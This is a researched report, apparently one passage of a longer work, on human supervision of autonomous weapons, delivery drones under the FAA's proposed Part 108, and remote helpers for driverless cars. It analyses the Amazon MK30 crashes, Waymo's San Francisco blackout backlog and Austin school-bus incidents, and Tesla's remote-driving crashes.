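Armed forces have a serious argument for weapons that work without a communications link. Jamming is now routine in war, and if all of a force's drones turn back when jamming starts, the force may lose the people they were meant to protect. Some senior US officials have said that the country may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising around uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial operating capability by October 2027.

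The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, starts from a different concern. A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where. In a position published in 2021, the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain, and on those that target people. For the rest, it wanted binding limits on:

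- the types of target, allowing only objects that are military by nature
- the duration, area and scale of use
- the situations of use, such as keeping the weapons away from places where civilians are present

It also called for effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported in August that the two organisations were still urging countries to adopt bans and restrictions.

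The ICRC's position and the American directive overlap more than is apparent from the public debate, since both include limits of time and area and some means of deactivation. The directive leaves commanders and operators to set those limits, while the ICRC wants international law to restrict what a commander may choose. The two also lead to different results under jamming. Operators cannot deactivate a weapon in time if the command cannot reach it, so the ICRC's rule would keep long autonomous attacks out of places where the link is unreliable, which is where armed forces most want to use them.

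Opponents of a treaty can object that software is hard to inspect and that an enemy might secretly ignore the limits. This is a strong objection to the time and area limits, which a user could change in minutes. It is a weaker objection to a ban on targeting people, because investigators could at least look for evidence in the weapon's wreckage and its pattern of attacks. A state can also adopt strict limits for its own weapons without waiting for its enemies, though it would give up some military advantage.

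When the link fails, the most defensible compromise is to let a weapon finish an attack on a military object that a person has already chosen, within a short time and a small area, and to make it break off otherwise. An enemy could then stop some attacks by jamming, but could not turn every weapon away at the last moment. The weapon would also have little time to do harm that nobody can stop. A defensive system that shoots down incoming missiles may need more freedom because it has only seconds to act, but it can have a person beside it with a wired stop.

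In 2026, states came close to agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. In September, a UN expert group adopted a final report, which Human Rights Watch considered a sufficient basis for treaty talks in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Midway through the review conference in November, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The weapons convention they were meeting under has 128 member states, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), and decides by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and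 Russian opposition.

### What outsiders can see

The American directive is public, but outsiders can rarely check whether a particular weapon complies with it. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. In January 2023 an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The directive requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, and provides for data collection after a weapon enters service. It does not require the department to publish any of this.

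For most military missions, the public has no access to the commands, sensor data, software version or reason for choosing a target. The available evidence, such as the video of the Navy collision and the S-70's vapour trails, often comes from leaks or bystanders. It can show where a vehicle went and what it hit, but seldom whether an operator pressed stop or whether the vehicle received the command.

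Auditors with official access can see more. In October 2026 the GAO reported on the Pentagon office set up to oversee responsible use of AI. The office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The audit also found that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

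Secrecy is justified for targeting software and for anything that would help an enemy jam a link, but much less so for the basic facts of an accident. The Air Force has released findings on lost MQ-9s that cover crew mistakes and missing lost-link plans, so the military can explain a failure publicly without disclosing everything about the aircraft. The Navy could release a similar notice about its boats, covering what commands the crew sent, whether the stop worked and what the Navy changed.

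According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, legislation under discussion in the Senate would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The reports would not necessarily be public. Bill text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would also legally require operators to keep a means to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in an unintended or illegal way. This requirement does not specify how operators would do that once an enemy has jammed the link.

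## One supervisor for many delivery drones, from 2024

Under Part 107, each American drone flight has a remote pilot, who needs an FAA waiver to fly the drone out of sight. Using one pilot per drone would be expensive for a large delivery service. Amazon wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. If the flights took 15 minutes each and were spread over 12 hours a day, about 28,500 drones would be in the air at once. Amazon would need that many pilots on duty with one per drone, or about 1,360 if each person supervised 21 drones.

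On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, that would make flights beyond the operator's sight routine. The FAA explained that it planned to "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations". The company running the fleet would be responsible for its safety, and no individual would need a pilot's licence. The final rule went to White House review in July 2026. The FAA then missed a deadline set by Congress, and the rule was still under review on 8 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), so the requirements may change.

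### What Part 108 would require

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* summarises the proposal for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Drones would operate from sites with controlled access and fly no higher than 400 feet (120 metres). Some could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg), including their load. They could fly over people but not over large outdoor gatherings such as concerts, and they would have to broadcast Remote ID. The FAA would approve each area of operation after the company had set out the area's boundaries and the approximate number of daily flights.

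A company would need either a permit or a certificate. A permit would cover lower-risk work and limit fleet size and drone weight. It would last two years and apply to a single type of operation, such as package delivery or surveying, according to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate. The FAA would review these operations more thoroughly and require the company to run a formal safety management system and a training programme.

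An operations supervisor and flight coordinators would share command authority. The supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole fleet and have final authority over it. The coordinators would oversee the drones in the air and intervene if necessary. A coordinator would need at least five hours' experience with the model of drone being flown in the previous 12 months, and could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week.

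The fact sheet lists both jobs as requirements for certificate holders. But DroneXL, which went through the proposed text, found that a company would need a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required one. If the FAA accepted instructions without that requirement, a drone could fly with nobody monitoring it. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to write such instructions, because a drone that needs no coordinator is cheaper to run. The FAA would have to check carefully any claim that a drone needs no coordinator, because the drones would not need traditional airworthiness certificates and manufacturers would test them against industry-agreed standards instead. Relying on a manufacturer's statements about its own drone caused problems for the British regulator at Goodwood.

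Companies would also have to ensure adequate radio coverage and have a procedure for lost link. The procedure has to work for a whole fleet, because one network failure can cut off every drone at once. If 21 drones all returned to a depot with one landing pad, and each landing took a minute, the last drone would have to wait 20 minutes. A drone built for 15-minute flights may not have enough battery to wait that long. With four pads, the longest wait would be five minutes.

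The mission record would include each flight's time, path, altitudes and landing places, and the names of the staff assigned to it. The FAA's summary does not list the coordinator's commands or the drone's sensor data, which investigators would need to work out why an intervention failed. The reporting rules would go further than Part 107 by requiring companies to report unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, and malfunctions that took a drone into an unauthorised area.

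### Buttons instead of joysticks

Coordinators could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen to give a drone simple commands, such as a change of speed, height or heading, and the autopilot would carry them out. The FAA calls this approach "simplified user interaction", and it rules out joysticks, throttles and pedals for direct control.

This is still a human override, but the command passes through the autopilot, so it may not help if the autopilot is faulty. The coordinator would then need a separate flight termination system.

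Industry groups and many operators objected to this part of the proposal, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). They said it would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing services that depend on skilled pilots. They also objected to the end of new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, since the proposal gave current waiver holders no clear way to move to the new system.

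### How many drones can one person supervise?

Researchers who study how people control robots use a simple estimate called fan-out:

drones per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can fly before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor then spends on it. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention after every 10 minutes of unattended flight, one supervisor can handle 600 ÷ 30 + 1, or 21, drones. The supervisor has time to attend to 20 other drones while one flies unattended, and the added 1 counts that drone.

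If each interaction takes 15 seconds longer because the coordinator has to work out which drone is calling and why, the number of drones one coordinator can supervise falls from 21 to 14. The formula assumes that the drones call one after another with no gaps or overlaps, so the coordinator of 21 drones is always busy but no drone ever waits.

Real calls would come at irregular times, and some would take longer than others. A standard queueing model with the same averages, but random timing, gives these results:

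| Drones | Share of time the coordinator is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 7 seconds |
| 10 | 46% | 19 seconds |
| 15 | 67% | 42 seconds |
| 21 | 87% | 95 seconds |

Increasing the number of drones from 10 to 21 makes the average wait five times as long. At 30 metres per second, roughly the cruising speed of Amazon's drone, an aircraft would travel almost 3 km in 95 seconds. A delay that long may be harmless if the drone needs instructions about a closed delivery address, but not if it has lost a motor.

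Even this model is valid only if the drones' problems are independent. A thunderstorm can reach all the drones in a delivery area within minutes, and a software fault can affect every drone running the same version. If all 21 drones request help at once, the last one waits 10 minutes. If each drone can wait safely for only two minutes, the coordinator reaches five in time.

For a shared emergency, safe waiting time should therefore replace neglect time in the formula. If each drone can wait safely for two minutes and needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can handle 120 ÷ 30 + 1, or 5 drones. A company with 21 drones would need five coordinators available, even if one were enough on a normal afternoon. Four of them could do other work, provided they could take over quickly. The company could also give the coordinator one command that sends every drone to a safe place, but this only helps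 if the same action is safe for all of them.

Drones sometimes fail in groups. On 21 December 2024, several drones in a light show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, lost control and descended rapidly, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. One hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. A supervisor checking the drones one at a time, for 30 seconds each, could not have prevented this.

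The FAA proposes to decide case by case whether one person may fly several drones at once, and the manufacturer would also have to allow it. A company's application should show how it would handle the worst failure that could affect several drones together, since that is hard to judge from an average workload.

### Two drones that cut their motors in the air

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has six propellers, takes off vertically, cruises like an aeroplane and drops its package from about 13 feet (4 metres). On 16 December 2024, an MK30 was returning to its landing pad at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, when it cut power to all six propellers at a height of 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Both crashed, and nobody was hurt. Ignoring air resistance, the first drone would have fallen for 3.7 seconds and hit the ground at about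 130 km/h.

A drone must detect when it has landed so that it can stop its propellers before they injure somebody or tip it over. If it misses a landing, the propellers keep turning, and if it wrongly detects one in the air, the normal shutdown command stops them mid-flight, as a kill switch would.

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report drawing on NTSB documents, says that wrong height readings from the lidar (laser) sensors led the software to register a landing and shut down the motors. A software update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record of one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

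Bloomberg described both drones flying through light rain, but FLYING says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The update is therefore better established as a cause than whatever interfered with the lidar.

The earlier MK27 had a further safeguard, according to people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Two metal prongs under the drone, called squat switches, were pushed in when it touched the ground. The software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. If each switch stuck in the pushed-in position once in 1,000 flights, a wrong lidar reading would shut down the motors only about 1 time in 500, when at least one switch had also stuck. Dirt or ice could jam both switches together, but an update that changed how the lidar read height would affect neither switch.

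Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented the crashes. But its spokesperson said the company had found ways to replicate "the removed sensors", so Amazon does not seem to dispute removing them. She would not explain how the replacement worked, but said Amazon now used several sensor inputs so that a wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident. That is a sensible correction, and it suggests that the drones that crashed lacked adequate protection against this fault.

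Besides using squat switches, the software could check for a landing by reducing power slightly before shutting down the motors. A hovering drone would start to drop, because it needs thrust to support its weight, and the software could then restore power. It could also keep the motors running if a pressure sensor showed that the drone was still 60 metres up.

Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025. It said the crashes were not the main reason and that it was also dealing with dust in Arizona, which could interfere with height readings. The FAA approved Amazon's changes, including those to the height sensing, on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April.

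During the pause, another MK30 crashed while Amazon was testing its emergency landing function. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), staff had deliberately put a cart in the delivery area and flown another drone above the MK30 to make it descend. The MK30 hit the cart and came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, swung back and forth, and crashed. The test was meant to be difficult, so it is little guide to how often this would happen in normal service. But it shows that automatic landing may not be safe when 21 drones need help, particularly if the ground below is cluttered.

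### The crane in Tolleson

Two MK30 drones in commercial service in Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same crane on 1 October 2025. *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), published by NTSB Reports, a site independent of the NTSB, reproduces the NTSB's account of the first collision. *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), on the same site, covers the second.

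| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| About 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47 | The first drone leaves the depot |
| 9:49 | It hits the crane, about 1.25 miles (2 km) away |
| 9:56 | The second drone leaves the depot |
| 9:58 | It hits the same crane |

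The planned route was about 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground, and the crane reached about 197 feet (60 metres). Both drones were badly damaged and a battery caught fire. The NTSB recorded no injuries, although Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* cites local reports that one person needed treatment for smoke inhalation.

Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so anything raised just after the morning scan could stand in the drones' path for about five hours before the next scan. The crane was already on the site at 6:58, so a crew that asked about parked cranes, as well as looking for raised ones, might have learned of it in time.

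The second collision is harder to excuse, because that drone left the depot about seven minutes after the first one crashed. The NTSB's account does not establish whether anyone at Amazon knew about the first crash by then. When a drone disappears on its route, a company could keep other drones off that route until somebody finds out why. If each false alarm stopped flights for 15 minutes, the result would be some late packages.

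Amazon said an internal review had found no fault in its systems, and it added visual inspections for moving obstructions before resuming service. More frequent inspections shorten how long a crane can go unnoticed, but workers can raise one in half an hour. The finding of no fault is also too narrow. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate "a systemic problem". That seems right, because the system includes the scans and the decision to launch another drone.

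A Pyka Pelican Cargo drone accident in 2026 had a similar cause. The aircraft hit a tree as it descended to land, then hit the ground. NTSB Reports (2026) gives the probable cause as an inaccurate obstacle height in the mission plan. One tree was about 15 feet (4.6 metres) taller than those around it, and the flight planners had missed it. The aircraft had no lidar or similar sensor that could have detected the tree and triggered an abort.

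Onboard sensing would have addressed both the tree and the crane, but only if it worked in flight. The MK30 is designed to make an emergency landing when it meets an unexpected obstacle, yet two hit the crane. In November 2025, another clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a delivery, and landed safely. Amazon reported the incident. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB considered the incident too minor to investigate. Under Part 108, it would be reportable as an unplanned landing.

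### Would a pilot have done better?

The FAA argues that the drone industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention, partly because nobody on board can take over. Supporters of automation can also point to mistakes by remote pilots, such as the wrong lever position that cut off the Predator B's fuel near Nogales. A coordinator who can only order a new height or heading could not cut off the fuel by mistake.

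Manual control would probably not have saved the drones at Pendleton. The first hit the ground less than four seconds after losing power, and drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average to make their first response. A pilot who reacted that quickly would have had about a second left to restart six motors and stop the fall. Calling every drone back after the first crash could have made things worse, because the fault appeared as the drones came in to land.

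The Tolleson collision better supports the case for a pilot in control. A pilot watching a forward camera might have seen the crane and steered around it. But a coordinator with a button for climbing could have avoided it too, so whether anyone was watching would have mattered more than the lack of a joystick. Someone dividing their time equally among 21 drones watches each one for only 5 per cent of the flight.

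The operators' objection is strongest for work such as inspecting a damaged bridge, where a skilled pilot may need to make small, unplanned movements. The FAA could allow manual control for those flights and still require simplified controls for a large delivery fleet. A company that wanted joysticks as a backup would then have to show that its staff could use them in an emergency, after weeks of flights without needing them.

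### Who gives way?

Pilots' associations focused on a different danger, collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a radio that broadcasts their position. Part 108 would require drones to give way to any aircraft broadcasting over ADS-B Out. Away from airports and busy airspace, crewed aircraft without the equipment would have to give way to drones.

The pilot may have no practical way to do this. The proposal would prohibit drones from transmitting ADS-B Out, and crewed aircraft do not normally receive Remote ID. If a crop-spraying aircraft at 60 metres per second and a drone at 30 are flying straight at each other, a pilot who first sees the drone at 300 metres has 3.3 seconds to recognise it and turn.

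The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-spraying pilots, said in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Firefighting and police helicopters also fly low, and DroneXL says that most police aircraft do not broadcast their position.

The FAA reopened the proposal for comments in January 2026 to ask about right of way and the devices that make aircraft electronically visible. Requiring every low-flying crewed aircraft to carry such a device would let drones avoid them, but it would put the cost on pilots who were flying there before the drones. Drone companies could instead pay for the devices or fit their drones with sensors that detect aircraft without them. Until drones can detect crewed aircraft in one of these ways, they should still have to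 give way, because crewed aircraft have people on board.

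## Remote helpers for driverless cars, 2025 to 2026

Waymo's remote helpers wait in a pool until a car sends a question, answer it and return to the pool. They do not watch over the cars, whereas the coordinator of a delivery fleet would oversee many drones and step in when one needed help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 helpers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one helper for every 43 cars.

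A few remote helpers can support many cars only if requests for help arrive at different times, and the arrangement is safe only if the helpers answer correctly. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, too many requests arrived at once. About three weeks later in Austin, a helper gave the wrong answer about a school bus.

Much of what the public knows about this work comes from the replies of seven companies that US senator Edward Markey questioned in February 2026. The file of replies opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from the driverless-truck company Aurora, and also contains letters from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Nuro, Motional and May Mobility.

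### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site where the cones form an unusual pattern. A request for help goes through these steps:

1. The software is unsure which lane the cones close, so it sends a request. It may do this even when it could proceed confidently, as an extra check.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free helper who has passed a test for that type of question.
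3. The helper sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The helper can also rewind the video.
4. The helper answers the question. In harder cases the helper can ask the car to use a particular lane or draw a path for it to consider.
5. The software compares the advice with what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
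6. Waymo logs the exchange, and the helper returns to the pool.

The software keeps driving throughout a request for help. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before a helper answers.

Waymo reports a median one-way message delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", mostly because a person has to look at the scene and decide. If it takes 5 seconds, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 25 metres. Network delay accounts for no more than about 2.5 metres of that, even when the helper is abroad. A faster connection would therefore do little to keep the advice up to date, and the check in step 5 matters much more.

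Helpers also assist after a crash. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl who ran out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had been travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A helper in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The girl reported minor injuries.

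After the Cruise crash, it is sensible to have a person check before a car moves again following a collision. But Waymo says its cars are designed to pull over after a collision even if no helper has confirmed it. This is safe only if the software can detect whether anyone is under the car, which Cruise's software could not do.

### Advising a car and driving it

Tesla gives its helpers more control. They can advise the car, change its path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards or, as a last resort, drive it. Tesla's letter says that a helper can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and that the software then limits the speed to 10 mph (16 km/h). The software also checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands.

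This is remote driving under the SAE definitions. Without it, a car that rejects all advice, or cannot find a way to follow it, will block the road until somebody arrives to move it.

It also makes a person with a limited view responsible for avoiding obstacles. In July 2025 a Tesla in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says neither car was carrying passengers.

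A third crash involving a remote operator followed in Houston. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had by then filed 22 crash reports for its automated cars, so remote operators were involved in about one in seven. Judging how risky remote driving is would also require knowing how many times operators took control. The first two cases became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped withholding the written accounts in its crash reports.

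The speed limit reduces the harm but does not prevent a collision. Suppose the operator takes 1 second to react, the connection adds 0.3 seconds and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car would travel about 8 metres before stopping if it was moving at 10 mph, and just over 1 metre if it was moving at 2 mph.

If a Waymo car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained helper can use a tool to prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph with its wheels at a fixed angle. Waymo says that it does not use remote drivers and that, as of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training. The tool still comes close to remote driving, because the helper decides when the car moves and which way its wheels point. For clearing a lane, it seems a better compromise than Tesla's, since a car rarely needs to go 10 mph to get out of the way.

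### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but the car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote helper before it goes. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks out of caution when its service was small.

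Like the heartbeat circuit described earlier, the checks keep a car from moving unless it receives an answer. This protects people at the junction from a car that has misread the signals, but a shortage of helpers leaves cars standing in the road.

Waymo (2026), in a filing to the CPUC, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Cars begin to detect dark signals and cross them without notable trouble |
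| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and tries to park its cars or bring them back |

Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could usually manage them. But the 829 cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. After more than 96 per cent of all these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the others.

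SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals. It also described "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but this must be the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars there. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

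Before Waymo explained the backlog, Bryant Walker Smith considered three possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have disabled the wireless network, the cars might have rejected all the helpers' suggestions, or Waymo might have mismanaged the queue of requests. Waymo's account points to a shortage of helpers as the main cause, though poor management of the queue could have made the backlog worse. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stuck in a line, answering the fifth car first frees none of them, so the system has to identify which car is in front.

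Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a live lane to wait for help should count as Level 4, and wants J3016 to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. The blackout is a good argument for setting them, because a stop in a travel lane still qualifies under the standard.

### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not published how many requests it received that evening or how many helpers were working. To illustrate how a shortage develops, suppose 1,000 cars each send 12 requests an hour, and each request takes a helper 30 seconds. One helper can answer 120 requests an hour, so answering all 12,000 takes 100 helpers working constantly. With 70 helpers, the company can answer 8,400 an hour, and the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour. After 10 minutes, 600 requests are in the queue, and the next car to send one waits more than four minutes.

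The backlog would not keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for an answer has no reason to send another question. If each car sends a request after every 5 minutes of driving, the queue settles at a steady size:

| Helpers | Time per request | Cars moving | Cars standing still | Wait before a helper responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 seconds | 700 | 300 | about 100 seconds |
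| 70 | 60 seconds | 350 | 650 | about 8 minutes |

The second row could describe a city where stalled cars block the streets and each request is harder to answer. Doubling the time per request makes the wait five times as long. The fan-out formula used for delivery drones gives 11 cars per helper with the first row's figures, so 91 helpers would be just enough if requests never overlapped.

Some of the 70 helpers on duty may also be unable to take a sudden rush of one type of request, because Waymo's helpers may answer only the types they have trained for.

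Waymo has since tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which lets the cars cross dark signals with fewer checks. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. In the example, halving the requests would reduce the helpers needed from 100 to 50 and would take effect much faster than hiring and training people.

But fewer checks also mean fewer chances to catch a mistake. If Waymo published how often helpers told a car not to cross, it could show how much safety it is giving up. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it had for each helper, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

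### School buses in Austin

When the Austin helper wrongly answered "No" on 12 January 2026, Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles over a different fault that could make them pass school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. The report does not mention a helper in any of these cases.

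Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and installed a correction in all the cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December.

The Austin school district counted 19 cases in which Waymo cars passed its buses. In one, the car drove by "while the student was still in the road", according to a district letter quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. The NTSB notes another case in Austin on 14 January 2026, two days after the helper's mistake, in which a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route.

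In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

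These statements are compatible, because the later incidents could have happened between November and March. Citations are also incomplete, since a driverless car gets one only if a camera or witness catches it. Schools are closed for much of the summer, which leaves fewer chances to break the rule. NHTSA has not found that the correction failed, but it is looking into what caused the later incidents. The helper's mistake accounts for only one of them, and NHTSA has withheld the total as confidential.

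In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman notes that Waymo refused a simpler precaution, the Austin school district's request to keep its cars off the road while school buses were operating. Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record with school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, while Waymo maintained that its cars did better than people.

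Waymo's best argument for continuing to operate is its overall safety record. It reports 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. A complete stand-down might have caused more injuries than it prevented if people had driven themselves instead. But that does not justify refusing a narrower limit. School buses run on known routes at known hours, so Waymo could have kept its cars off those streets for a few hours a day until it had shown that its correction worked.

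The NTSB's preliminary report of March 2026 remains its latest published account of the Austin case. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Can a car reject a wrong answer?

All seven companies told Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. The claim is believable when the danger is a visible obstacle, such as a cyclist about to enter the path a helper has drawn, because the car's sensors can detect it. Waymo says it tests this in every software release.

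The Austin helper made a different kind of mistake. The software had requested help because it could not interpret the scene with confidence. If it had been able to tell when to reject the helper's "No", it would not have needed the help.

Even if helpers rarely make mistakes, their answers can often be wrong when they contradict software that is already confident. If the software is 90 per cent sure that a bus has its signals on, the signals are on in 900 of 1,000 such encounters. Helpers who answer wrongly 1 time in 100 would say "No" for 9 of those 900 buses. They would correctly say "No" for 99 of the other 100, so 9 of the 108 "No" answers, or 1 in 12, would be wrong. If the software is 99 per cent sure, half of the "No" answers would be wrong.

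Even if helpers are right 99 times in 100, a helper's answer can therefore be a poor reason to drive past a bus when the car's own evidence strongly contradicts it. The NTSB has not published the confidence level of Waymo's software, what the helper saw on the screen or why the helper answered "No".

A safer design would keep the car where it was after a "yes" and let it pass after a "no" only if the sensors detected no flashing lights or extended stop arm, or if a second helper agreed. Cars would sometimes wait behind a parked bus unnecessarily, but the delay would be only a minute or so, whereas failing to stop when required could kill a child. Waymo could not double-check every kind of request without doubling its helpers' work, which would have made the San Francisco backlog worse, but school buses are rare enough for the extra check to be manageable.

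Waymo's recall report shows another limit to the companies' claim. According to the report, the cars' systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions remained fully functional as the cars passed stopped buses. Those systems provide some protection, but a child can run out from in front of a bus too late for any car to stop. Traffic law requires drivers to wait because they cannot see everyone who might step out. Software that rejects only advice likely to cause a collision with something it can detect will still accept advice to break that rule.

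Tesla's software limited how fast remote operators could drive its cars but did not prevent their crashes into a fence and a barricade.

Companies could test their claim that cars can reject helpers' advice by deliberately giving the cars wrong answers, in simulation and on closed courses. These would include mistakes about meaning, such as calling a school bus an ordinary van, as well as paths through obstacles. The share of wrong answers that the cars acted on would be far more informative than the companies' assurance. Waymo says in its letter that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed its helper programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's recommended practice. The audit covered training, safety and the way helpers work. The letter gives no error rate for the helpers or for the cars' checks.

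### What the companies told Senator Markey

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares the seven companies, using their letters and later correspondence:

| Company | Where the helpers work | One-way delay in milliseconds | Can a helper drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140; 500 at worst | No |
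| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the helper, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | No |

About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines. They must hold a Philippine driving licence and train on local American road rules, but do not need an American licence. The senator's office considers this an unprecedented risk. Waymo replied that its overseas staff have clean driving records and that it reserves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for a US team.

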